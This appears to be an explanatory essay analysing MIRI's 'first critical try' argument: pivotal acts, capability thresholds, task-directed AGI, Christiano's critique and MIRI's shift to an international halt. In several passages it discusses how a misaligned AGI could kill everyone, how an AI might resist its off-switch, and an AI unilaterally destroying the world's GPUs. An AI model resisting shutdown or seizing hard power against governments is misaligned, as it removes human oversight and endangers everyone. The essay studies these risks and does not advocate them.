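# The pivotal-act system as the critical point in first-try arguments about AI alignment

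## The dangerous period and the system meant to end it

AI alignment is the work of getting an artificial intelligence to pursue what its developers intend. In arguments about alignment, the "first critical try" is the first time anyone runs an AI so capable that it would kill everyone if it pursued the wrong thing. Whoever runs it would need to have solved alignment already, since nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looked for this critical system among those that could carry out a "pivotal act", an action that stops anyone else from building a world-destroying AI. They concluded that an AI able to do this could also destroy the world itself.

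MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. By its own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Over the next three years, Yudkowsky came to see that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem. It took its present name in 2013. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a main source for the argument, is a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone.

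MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment. Its president, Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. He puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 50%, according to International Business Times' *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026).

### The terms of the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and reason across most domains at least as well as people do. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives examples ranging from hard questions in theoretical physics to handling social situations. A chess program is not an AGI, however well it plays, because it cannot draft a contract or learn to run a laboratory.

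Unlike stricter definitions of alignment, the one used in the first-try argument does not require an AI to share human values exactly or come with a proof of good behaviour. An AGI that designs a vaccine on request and leaves people alive and in charge afterwards counts as aligned, even if its views on ethics are debatable. Yudkowsky requires even less. In *AGI Ruin* he says he would accept a powerful AGI that completes some pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. His pessimism therefore does not depend on demanding perfection, and critics cannot answer it by pointing out that imperfect systems are often good enough.

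The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could build an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. One careful developer does not end it. If a company builds an AGI in January, has doubts about it and keeps it switched off, a less careful rival may still build one by December, because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that AI runs on, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky estimates that five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leader can. He gives no derivation, but the argument depends only on somebody reckless following before long. He also thinks that an agreement among the large developers to hold back would only delay the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

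Yudkowsky therefore thinks that building something weak and harmless does not help much. A system is passively safe if it is too weak to do great harm, whatever it is trying to do. His example is a sponge, which needs no alignment but does nothing to stop Facebook's AI laboratory, his stock example of a rival, from destroying the world six months later. He compares an AGI performing a pivotal act to a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only while people actively maintain the properties that prevent a meltdown.

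A pivotal act would end the dangerous period. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the standard definition, which covers actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately strict because almost any good deed has some effect on how AI turns out, and a researcher seeking a grant can always trace one. For example, the researcher could argue that robotic trucks cause unemployment, which slows growth, which makes countries hostile, which leads them to race to build AI. The entry rules out this kind of reasoning. The LessWrong writer Raemon thought people had missed this warning, and complained in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022) that most had picked up the term from context without reading the entry.

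Arbital's examples of achievements that fall short of being pivotal include curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis has now been proved. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof in November 2026, developed with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The proof is a library of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct a day later. The proof is an enormous achievement, but it made it no harder for a reckless developer to build a dangerous AGI. The example does not show whether the same model could do something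 pivotal if asked.

Arbital also illustrates which events count as pivotal by comparing AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that turns out badly. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal. A card that changes the aces left in the deck from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though the dealing continues.

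The second card stands for a proposal in which a limited AI scans fifty human researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them about 27 years to work on alignment for each day outside. That would greatly improve the odds, but it would not by itself stop others from building a world-destroying AI. The first-try argument needs a narrower sense of "pivotal act", in which the act improves humanity's chances by preventing others from building such an AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying all the GPUs in the world, which he does not recommend but uses to indicate roughly how much power the task would take. The pivotal-act system is the least capable AI with which someone could carry out a pivotal act in this narrower sense.

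The first critical try is the first occasion on which an alignment failure would be fatal, so that nobody could learn from it. Yudkowsky returned to the idea in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), using the example of NASA's Viking 1 lander. The lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its engineers had planned for this sort of trouble by building it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to manage the battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The engineers had corrected many earlier problems, but the lander could no longer receive signals from Earth, so they could not correct this one and never regained contact.

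The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that a critical try need not be alarming. His example is a sip from a new bottle of water. If the bottle held a deadly poison, the drinker could not learn from the mistake, but people drink from new bottles every day because poison is so unlikely. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get a difficult thing right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising where failure does less harm. A critical try becomes frightening when failure is reasonably likely and practice on safer systems does not prepare anyone for the real one. Yudkowsky accepts that earlier systems can teach people something, but he doubts that it will be enough.

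### Two thresholds on one scale

Suppose a single number from 0 to 100 could measure how capable an AI is, with the sponge at 0. The required capability, R, is the lowest level sufficient to end the acute risk period, so the pivotal-act system is exactly at R. The danger threshold, D, is the lowest level at which a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe that nobody recovers from. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters.

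| Thresholds | Weakest system that can end the danger | If that system is misaligned | Systems between the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 70, D = 50 | 70 | It could kill everyone | Lethal if misaligned, and too weak to end the danger |
| R = 40, D = 60 | 40 | People survive and can try again | Able to end the danger, and too weak to kill everyone |

With R at 70 and D at 50, a developer who wants to end the danger with an AI eventually has to run a system at 70, which would be lethal if misaligned, and rely on its motives. Systems below 50 are useful for practice and research, but they don't end the danger, and rivals keep advancing.

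With R at 40 and D at 60, a system that is harmless in the sense that matters here would be enough, because the developer could stop at 45. The developer would still have to get the system to work, and a misaligned one might botch the job or do expensive damage. But people would be left to find the fault and try again, many times if necessary, so alignment would be an ordinary engineering problem with a deadline.

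The coupling is the claim that R is at least as high as D. If it is true, any system that could save the world could also end it. The claim also holds when the two thresholds are equal. If both are 55, for example, the weakest system that could save the world is also the weakest that could end it.

At the other extreme, an R of 0 would mean that people could end the danger today without AI, so they would have no reason to wait for any system. Yudkowsky uses the phrase "pivotal weak act" for the case in between, where people need an AI to end the danger but a passively safe one is enough. He and his critics disagree about which of the two orderings holds. He says flatly in *AGI Ruin* that no pivotal weak act exists. His critics think that the useful systems may come first, or that many smaller steps could achieve as much as one large act.

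A single scale is a simplification that hides some relevant details. The model behind the Riemann proof may be far beyond any human at one task and unremarkable at another, so R and D may each stand for a mixture of skills, and the two mixtures may differ. D also depends partly on what people allow a system to access. Yudkowsky's list of dangerous systems includes an AI that can build microscopic machinery and has permission to do so, and, separately, an AI that can build it and can also get onto the internet without permission and pay a human to assemble the parts. The second AI needs more skills than the first to do the same harm.

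The thresholds also depend on the state of the world. Carlsmith ties the critical try to the point at which AIs could take over if they tried, and stresses that this point depends on how strong everyone else is. Better defences would raise D. If R were 60 and new defences raised D from 50 to 65, D would move from below R to above it without any change in the AIs. R can change too, since it is harder to stop twenty rivals than two. Asserting the coupling therefore means making a claim about the rivals and defences of a particular period as much as about the nature of intelligence.

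With R at 70 and D at 50, failure first becomes fatal at 50. A company that happened to reach 55 would be running a system that could kill everyone but could not end the danger, and that system's first run would surely count as critical. Yudkowsky's definition in *AGI Ruin* fits this, because it depends only on danger and places the critical try at the level where unaligned operation kills everybody. Yet three items later in the same list, he writes that the system people need to align is one that can carry out a pivotal act. The critical try would seem to belong at D, but MIRI's writers, who worked backward from what a rescue would require, looked for it at R.

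## How MIRI defined the critical system by working backward

Raemon dates Arbital's entry on pivotal acts to 2015, seven years before *AGI Ruin*. "Pivotal" originally applied to an AI destroying the world as well as to one saving it. According to Arbital, researchers repeatedly found that they had no clear way to refer to the winning actions alone, and by late 2021 they had narrowed "pivotal" to good events. The entry now calls the bad ones "existential catastrophes" and uses "astronomically significant events" for both kinds.

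Arbital's term for the AIs that alignment researchers should worry about still uses the old grouping. An "advanced agent" is one with enough cognitive capacity to cause an astronomically significant event, positive or negative, so an AI qualifies if it could either save the world or destroy it. On the invented scale from 0 to 100, counting only rescues that end the acute risk period, an AI becomes advanced at the lower of R and D. If R is 70 and D is 50, an AI becomes advanced at 50, when it could kill everyone but couldn't end the acute risk period. If R is 40 and D is 60, it becomes advanced at 40, when it could end that period but lacks the ability to kill everyone.

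Arbital uses the same name for both of these AIs and has no separate term for an AI that could rescue people without being able to kill them. Such an AI would refute the coupling, the claim that R is at least as high as D, though Arbital's definition does not itself assert the coupling.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists abilities that could make an AI advanced and the problems that come with them. It gives no neat definition because an AI could become powerful in several ways. For example, an AI might start to resist being switched off once it knows that it runs on a computer with an off-switch and can plan across many fields at once. The list also includes enough engineering skill to develop "pivotal material capabilities", such as factories that quickly copy themselves, mastery of biology, or molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom). An AI with that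 skill counts as potentially pivotal even if it does badly at everything else.

The same entry contains an early form of the first-try idea. People may need to have solved a problem by the time an AI first crosses the relevant threshold, so the threshold does not mark when to start thinking about it. In the off-switch example, developers would want to have a way to prevent resistance before the AI understands that the switch exists.

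### Guarding the term

Arbital calls "pivotal act" a guarded term. *Guarded definition* explains that people who expect pressure to stretch a concept reserve a word for its narrow core, and others are then supposed not to broaden that word's meaning. In the entry's example, Alice argues that shoppers choosing food in a supermarket are an instance of natural selection because people are natural objects, and that an evolutionary biology programme should therefore fund her study of them. Bob and his colleagues start saying "ecologically natural selection" when they mean birds breeding in the wild. If Alice then argues that the new term covers supermarkets too, she commits an extreme discourtesy.

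In AI safety, the pressure comes from people who want their own project to count. According to Arbital, one sign of a strained case is that the project contributes to some large pool of good things that has many other inputs. One example is an AI locked in a box and allowed to output only proofs of theorems that people chose in advance, within Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. A program checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. It would be a strain to argue that this device counts because it advances mathematics and mathematics helps alignment research, since many other things also advance mathematics. Nobody has a plan that would save the world if only people knew which theorems had proofs, though Arbital adds that MIRI would make the device a high priority if a reader found one.

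The boxed prover is an attempt at what Arbital calls limited AI. The central question for such proposals is which pivotal act an AI could perform even if its other abilities were limited enough to make it much safer to build. Safe systems that can't perform a pivotal act are trivial to make, and examples include Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it.

*Relevant limited AI* poses the question as an open problem and describes kinds of task that might solve it. One kind has a goal that is exceptionally easy to specify. Another could be done by a system that runs known algorithms and does not improve itself. In a third, the AI has so few options that people could foresee them all, but one is still a solution they could not have found otherwise. Any of these would come close to the pivotal weak act that Yudkowsky later said does not exist.

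A commenter on the entry thought its standard was too low. If a safe AI costs ten times as much to run as an unsafe one that does the same things, people would need very good coordination to stop anyone from deploying the cheaper one. The commenter therefore wanted safe systems that act in the world nearly as effectively as any unsafe system made with the same technology. The reply conceded that the definition depends on how fast AI takes off. A single task done once may be enough if one project pulls far ahead, but if many projects advance together, a safe AI has to keep up with its competitors for as long as they exist.

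### The least dangerous thinking

MIRI thought the first AI to build was one that does a job and stops. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can finish with a bounded amount of effort. The alternative is a "sovereign", an AGI that pursues long-term goals on its own. Explaining "cure cancer" to a task-directed AGI so that it does not kill the patients would be hard, but probably easier than explaining everything that people value. According to the entry, this reduces the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". One disadvantage it lists is that users will be tempted to misuse a task-directed AGI for as long as they have it.

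A limited job may need only limited abilities, so developers could try to give the AI only those. In *Limited AGI*, an entry from February 2017, Yudkowsky preferred an AI that never searches for dangerous answers over one that searches and must return the right answer. He also warned that such limits are harder to design than they look, because more power is useful for almost any task and an AI can often derive a particular ability from more general ones.

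Yudkowsky's *Minimality principle*, last edited that October, turned this preference into a rule for the first AGI. Because each small increase in the AGI's power will make it slightly more dangerous, it should carry out the least dangerous plan that prevents the AGIs following it from destroying the world six months later. The least dangerous plan is the one that requires the least dangerous thinking by the AGI, even if another plan involves fewer actions that look risky in the ordinary sense.

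Yudkowsky's rule can reverse the obvious ranking of plans. Suppose one plan uses an AGI to design disruptive industrial machinery, and another uses it to talk every head of government into a treaty. The treaty plan requires an AGI that understands human minds well enough to change them, which the machinery plan may not require. An adviser following the rule could well recommend the machinery, even though the treaty plan looks gentler because nothing gets damaged.

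Yudkowsky applied the rule inside the AGI too. Searching every field for strategies to reach a goal is dangerous, though the AGI may sometimes have to do it. Its designers should keep most searches within one field and make wider searches rare and visible. They should also require operators to approve the wider searches beforehand and check the results afterwards.

Yudkowsky was still ranking plans this way in September 2021, in a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, moderated by Soares. They discussed whether the pivotal act could be to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky objected that an AI solving alignment would seem to have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He considered both more dangerous than engineering nanotechnology, and said it would make more sense to do some other pivotal act first. Ngo thought alignment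 work seemed less dangerous because it meant solving intellectual problems rather than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every AI output has effects in the world, whatever the programmers call the task.

### From a good future back to a minimal AGI

MIRI's December 2017 fundraising appeal gives the fullest account of where the first AGI fits into a rescue (MIRI, 2017). MIRI started from the outcome it wanted, looked for the most likely way to reach it, then for the most likely way to reach that step, and continued until it arrived at something people could do at the time. The resulting eight-step chain describes how success would most plausibly come about, if it does, but does not predict success.

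The chain starts in the far future, when humanity works out the best possible long-run outcome and brings it about (step 1). MIRI thought that almost nobody could confidently say what such an outcome looks like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in a version of it would make catastrophic mistakes. People would therefore need a stable period to improve their judgement and knowledge, and perhaps to solve the full alignment problem for AGIs that act on their own (step 2). Such a period cannot begin while somebody might destroy the world at any moment, so the acute risk period has to end first (step 3).

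Putting these steps in order makes the first AGI's task much smaller, because it only has to keep a good future possible, without having to specify what that future should be. *Value achievement dilemma* describes a task-directed AGI in this role as a band-aid that could prevent later AGI projects from destroying the world, even if it were only narrowly aligned and could not solve the whole problem.

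To end the acute risk period, people would need some technology that reduces the risk (step 4). MIRI wrote that several plausible future technologies could do this, but did not name them. AGI enters the chain only at step 5, as the most likely way to get one of these technologies soon enough. MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the period. The choice of AGI depends partly on this forecast, because if another suitable technology came first, people could end the period without AGI. MIRI also expected that, if anyone could use early AGI safely at all, a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks would be enough.

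Step 6 is the construction of a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period. MIRI expected alignment to be very difficult and thought every extra capability would make it substantially harder. If R is 70, for example, developers should build a system at 70 and resist going on to 90. The minimal aligned AGI is thus the pivotal-act system with the added requirement that it be aligned.

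MIRI thought that building the system would require two things. First, the project would need a technological lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety (step 7a), along with tight security, trustworthy leadership and a commitment to the common good. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all its conditions. Second, the developers would need to understand the system's internal workings well enough to say which problems each part was working on and why the parts were safe together (step 7b). MIRI compared this to secure software, whose designers can explain simply why it has no unforeseen weaknesses.

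That kind of understanding depends on early choices, so the last step is for leading researchers to steer toward types of AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align (step 8). MIRI expected that most types could not be aligned afterwards without delays of several years. It thought its own research could help with this step. At the time, that research included work on decision theory and on how an AI should reason about a world that includes the AI itself.

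The chain defines the system by what it has to accomplish. The danger from AGI makes the rescue necessary and is also the reason to limit the system's capabilities. But MIRI's reasoning led to R without measuring D, since no step includes an estimate of how weak an AI would have to be for its failure to be survivable. The demands in step 7 suggest that MIRI expected a failure at R to be very bad. A project would hardly need a complete account of its system's thinking if it could find out what was wrong by running the system and watching it fail.

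Some readers took "minimal aligned AGI" to mean "minimally aligned AGI", a system with only as much alignment as it needs to get by. MIRI later added a correction to the appeal to explain that "minimal" refers to capabilities. The correction quotes Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, on the related mistake of thinking that MIRI wanted developers to keep the system weak instead of working hard on its safety. Bensinger wrote that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and also give it as few capabilities as possible.

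### Pivotal acts that leave the danger in place

MIRI's 2017 chain depends on ending the acute risk period. A pivotal act in Arbital's wider sense does not have to end that period, as the case of the fifty uploaded researchers shows. The AI in that case is a "behaviorist genie", which can build molecular machinery but is not allowed to model human minds in much detail. It therefore has to work out how to make the brain-scanning device without simulating whole brains as tests.

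At 10,000 times normal speed, a six-month lead over the nearest rival gives the researchers about 5,000 years to solve alignment. Arbital counts the upload as pivotal because the best strategy afterward is drastically different from the one before. The upload also passes the test that the boxed prover fails, because these would be the only uploads in the world rather than one more contribution to a large pool. But the rival would still be working, and if the researchers failed to solve alignment, everyone might die even though somebody had carried out a pivotal act.

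Other items on Arbital's lists also show that being pivotal is not the same as stopping reckless developers. Arbital counts enhancing human intelligence as pivotal if the best enhanced people become significantly smarter than anyone alive, even though this wouldn't stop anyone from building AI. It lists a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline case, although such a government might be able to stop every reckless developer.

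In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, Raemon complained that people were using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One reply pointed out that a delay can count if something else makes use of it. For example, six years would be enough if people had a second plan that was sure to work as long as humanity survived for six years after the first AGI. Without such a plan, the act would have to let people hold AGI back for as long as they turned out to need.

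The difference affects which system is critical in the first-try argument. Uploading researchers may require a weaker or stronger AI than stopping rivals would. R applies only to the job of ending the danger. In the upload case, the researchers might well have to build a second AI for that job, and that AI would be the pivotal-act system. The genie would still be on Yudkowsky's list of dangerous systems, because it can build and deploy nanotechnology.

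### The argument in five steps

By 2021 Yudkowsky had put a time limit on the rescue. In the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, he described a best case in which only a very few actors have AGI for somewhere between three months and two years. Those few could choose not to scale their systems up to the point of destroying the world. Before the period ran out and too many others had the same code, one of them would have to use an AGI to prevent the destruction. He therefore wanted the least dangerous and most easily aligned thing to do with an AGI, as in the minimality principle, but it had to be powerful enough to work. *AGI Ruin* presented much the same reasoning the following year as separate items in a list. Yudkowsky did not write in terms of R and D, but his argument can take this form:

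1. Someone must end the acute risk period by a decisive act.
2. That act takes an AI with a capability of at least R.
3. R is at least as high as D.
4. Misaligned operation at or above D is fatal to everyone.
5. So alignment must already work when the pivotal-act system first runs.

The word "must" in the opening premise is stronger than anything in MIRI's 2017 appeal. In 2017, MIRI presented its chain as the most likely route to a good outcome, and added in a footnote that other routes were probable enough to deserve some of the world's resources. Yudkowsky later writes in *AGI Ruin* that whoever has AGI while few others do must carry out a pivotal act.

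R is defined as the lowest capability sufficient for the act, so the claim that the act takes at least R is informative only if R is above zero, meaning that people need an AI to perform the act. MIRI's reason for believing this in 2017 was that AGI would probably arrive before any other suitable technology. Yudkowsky argued more directly to Ngo that if the act did not require superintelligence, people could do it now, and that as far as he could see, no such act existed.

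The 2017 chain does not contain the coupling, which is the premise that R is at least D. Yudkowsky supports this premise in *AGI Ruin* with his usual example of burning all GPUs. An AI that could do this could also build nanotechnology, and he thinks any realistic alternative would also require a dangerously capable AI.

The fourth premise is that a misaligned AI would cause such a catastrophe, whereas the definition of D requires only that it could. Yudkowsky does not distinguish the two, because he defines a dangerous level of intelligence as one at which unaligned operation kills everybody on Earth.

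If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows. If the coupling is false, the argument gives no reason to think that a failure of the pivotal-act system would be fatal. The conclusion also sets only a deadline for alignment, which would have to work sooner if a developer first ran a weaker system that was already above D.

The five steps don't imply that the first run will go badly. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he expects everyone to die because people cannot do certain dangerous things correctly on the very first try and before much easier technologies spread. This is a further claim about how much people can learn from weaker systems and how long they have to learn it. Someone who disagreed with him about either could accept all five steps and still expect people to survive.

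## Why ending the danger was said to need a very capable system

The first-try argument depends on R being high. If R were 5 on the invented scale, the argument would fail, because a system that weak could hardly kill everyone. Yudkowsky thought R was very high, reasoning from what it would take to stop the other people who would be building AI.

### Rivals and the time limit

In Yudkowsky's best case, the leading developer has between three months and two years before too many others have AGI. A leader with a harmless system could spend that time curing diseases or publishing safety research, but the other groups would still catch up.

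These other groups need not be large. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that, over time, actors with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power become able to build AGI. Stopping one competitor is therefore not enough. If somebody stopped Facebook's laboratory, an open-source project might still destroy the world a year later. A pivotal act has to deal with everyone who could catch up, including groups that do not exist yet.

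Yudkowsky calls the resulting problem the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. When people suggest using AI only for some task that seems safe, he sometimes answers that the task takes more powerful thinking than it appears to, but more often that it would not stop rival developers. One of his examples is letting the then-unreleased GPT-4 loose on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments. He thinks that would be cool, but a reckless developer could ignore the arguments and carry on.

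His estimate of how long a leader stays ahead looks reasonable so far. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that the leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he added that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI give similar figures in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). They estimate that if the US alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the US and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

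Short leads over rivals are a good reason to think that a useful act must affect those rivals, but they do not establish how capable an AI would have to be to do this. A rival might stop because an AI disabled its computers, or because its own government ordered it to, and the government order might require no AI.

### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky bases his estimate of the capability needed on his usual example, destroying the world's GPUs. In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, the AI would do this with self-replicating nanotechnology that works in the open air and melts the chips. He used the example to indicate both how much power a pivotal act would need and how far the act would be outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider acceptable to discuss.

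He said he had another act in mind, which he did not name, that would be easier to align but just as unacceptable politically. By using GPUs as the example, he could discuss the level of power needed and still tell anyone outraged that he was not proposing that act.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls the example of burning all GPUs a "mild overestimate". It is an overestimate because the machines would have to hunt down chips all over an extremely complicated world, and their designers would have to get many details right so that the machines destroyed only GPUs. An easier act should be available. He adds that if the example were not an overestimate, burning all GPUs would be the smallest task that works, and he could no longer deny that he recommended it.

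He considers the overestimate mild because he thinks any realistic substitute would also take a dangerously capable AI. He also uses the example to test alignment proposals, asking how someone could use each one to align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. In his view, many clever proposals turn out to apply only to systems too weak for the job, or to systems that would not be easy to align after all.

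The example of burning all GPUs is better evidence of what capability would be enough than of what is necessary. If burning all GPUs takes an AI at 75, then the required level, R, is at most 75. For R to be around 70, there must also be no act that would end the danger and that an AI at 40 could carry out. Yudkowsky's word "mild" amounts to a claim that no such act exists. The natural evidence for that claim would be the easier act he had in mind, but readers cannot examine it because he has not disclosed it.

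Yudkowsky says that people have looked for weaker acts that would end the danger and found none. This is some evidence that such acts are rare or do not exist. But those who searched were largely people who worked on the technical side of AI, and they would have been more likely to notice a clever use of an AI than a workable way to get governments to cooperate. MIRI later acknowledged that it had spent most of its time on alignment research and on outreach to technical audiences.

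### What people could already do

Yudkowsky's more general argument for a high R, which he put to Ngo, is that people could already perform the act if it did not require superintelligence. In *AGI Ruin* he explains that they cannot because anyone who tries to end the danger faces opponents who are about as capable and do not want to be stopped. Getting past them would take an AI that can do things its makers were not close to working out for themselves.

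This argument treats the obstacle as a lack of ability. That is partly right, since no company can force every other company and government to stop building AI. But governments acting together could close chip factories, inspect data centres and prosecute people who train forbidden systems, all without any new invention. They have not done so because they do not want to, or because each fears that the others would cheat.

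A superhuman AI could make governments' agreement unnecessary by overpowering or outwitting them. But governments could also come to agree for other reasons, such as a frightening accident or a change in public opinion. Yudkowsky's inference therefore assumes that governments will stay unwilling for as long as it matters. Without this assumption, the fact that nobody can end the danger today does not show that ending it next year would take a powerful AI.

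Even if governments never change their minds, the inference shows only that R is above zero. R could still be 20 or 40, in which case a system well short of superintelligence would be enough. Yudkowsky therefore also relies on his judgement that no system able to stop every rival is weak enough to be safe. He may be right, but this does not follow from people's present inability to stop each other.

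### Hard power or policy

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped pioneer training AI with human feedback, disputed the assumption about politics in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*. He pointed out that many of Yudkowsky's pivotal acts require an AI laboratory to gain a decisive strategic advantage, here meaning overwhelming hard power. It would then use that power for something fairly limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers.

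A laboratory strong enough to take every government's GPUs would also be strong enough to dictate a new world order. Christiano thinks existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Even if the laboratory promised to do nothing beyond destroying the chips, a government would have no good reason to trust it. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret and how effectively governments would respond to that possibility.

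Yudkowsky himself thinks that building a sufficiently powerful AI carries an overwhelming risk of killing everyone. Christiano therefore argued that anyone who preferred that route to ordinary policy influence would need to be extremely confident that ordinary influence will fail. He allowed that someone who knew far more about government than he did might have grounds for such confidence, but he did not think Yudkowsky knew that much.

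Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments have a 5% chance of agreeing to stop dangerous AI development in time, and that a careful laboratory has a 20% chance of being the first to build a pivotal-act system and a 10% chance of aligning it if so. The laboratory's route then has a 2% chance of working, so the political route is more likely to work even though it will probably fail. The more pessimistic someone is about alignment, the better the political route looks by comparison. Christiano thought the political route's chances were much higher than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of humanity's chances of survival.

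He did not think the political route was easy. He agreed with Yudkowsky that stopping the development of powerful AI would take a kind of international coordination that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and countries had less to gain by defecting. In 2019 he thought humanity had a 50-50 chance of rising to a new challenge with very large stakes, but the response to COVID-19 made him less confident.

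Christiano's point about governments implies a higher R for anyone who insists on using force. An AI at 70 might be able to destroy the world's GPUs if nobody resisted, but the laboratory might need an AI at 80 if major powers did everything they could to prevent this. So Yudkowsky may well be right that a unilateral act requires a very capable system, but wrong that people must resort to such an act. Christiano also doubted that reducing the danger takes any single decisive act.

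MIRI's governance researchers later reached a similar view of a state seeking control by force. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a project in which the US government races to build advanced AI and establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. This is close to a pivotal act run by a state. They think the project would carry a high risk of losing control to AI, of war and of locking in a bad political order. They also describe a scenario in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects because a breakthrough could upset the balance of power. A developer planning a pivotal act might face similar interference long before its system was ready.

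### MIRI's turn to an international halt

In 2023 MIRI changed its strategy and made its main aim an international agreement by the major governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood the technology far better. If governments were not yet willing to do that, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects if they later decided to.

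MIRI's account of the change confirms that its earlier view rested partly on politics. The difficulties of enacting and enforcing such an agreement had seemed so obvious that MIRI placed much more hope in using aligned AI to deal with proliferation. It changed its mind because it lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because it found the public and policymakers more receptive than it had expected. For example, Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking those present for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

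Scher and colleagues have since worked out what an agreement could contain. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is strict, since some AI models on the market in 2025 had been trained with about four or five times as much computation.

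To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's powerful H100 AI chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also restrict research on better training algorithms, because otherwise developers could build more capable AIs within the same limit.

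None of this requires a superhuman AI. Inspectors, intelligence agencies and police would do the work, and the small number of companies in the chip supply chain would make it easier. If governments agreed to the plan, R could be close to zero. Scher and colleagues believe that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but that the political will for it does not yet exist. Yudkowsky's inference from people's present inability to hold the danger back does not distinguish between lacking the technical means and lacking the will to use them.

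The halt may not stay enforceable for long. Scher and colleagues warn that better AI methods or the spread of hardware could make the agreement much harder to verify. If a dangerous AI eventually needed only the chips in somebody's garage, inspectors would have little chance of finding it. Yudkowsky's point about increasingly weak actors would then apply to the halt as well, and people might need AI to enforce it.

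A halt may also only pause the acute risk period. Barnett and Scher say one drawback of a halt is that it is not a complete strategy, and they think people might need decades of research before they could safely resume AI development. If the agreement collapsed before then, the danger would return. Soares and Yudkowsky would rather use the time to make people more intelligent, for example through uploading, and leave alignment to those smarter people.

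*AGI Ruin* had already made an exception for a complete worldwide stop to progress in hardware and software, which was a way out in principle. MIRI's later turn to a halt therefore does not mean that it came to think R was low for someone acting against everyone else's will. MIRI was still pessimistic about politics. It said that its policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

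MIRI gave up the idea that somebody has to build a pivotal-act system, which changes the first-try argument considerably. If governments could hold a halt for as long as necessary, R would be zero and the coupling would be false. The coupling can then hold only where governments will not agree. The remaining claim is that if rivals refuse to stop, stopping them takes a very powerful AI. MIRI now treats the danger of building such an AI as a reason for governments to agree.

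### Attempts to restrain rivals in 2026

Several proposals in 2026 tested whether rivals can restrain themselves, or get governments to restrain them, without a pivotal-act system. In September, Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Donald Trump dismissed the calls and said the claim that AI will destroy the world was a hoax. The Chinese newspaper Global Times saw Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI, as the blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

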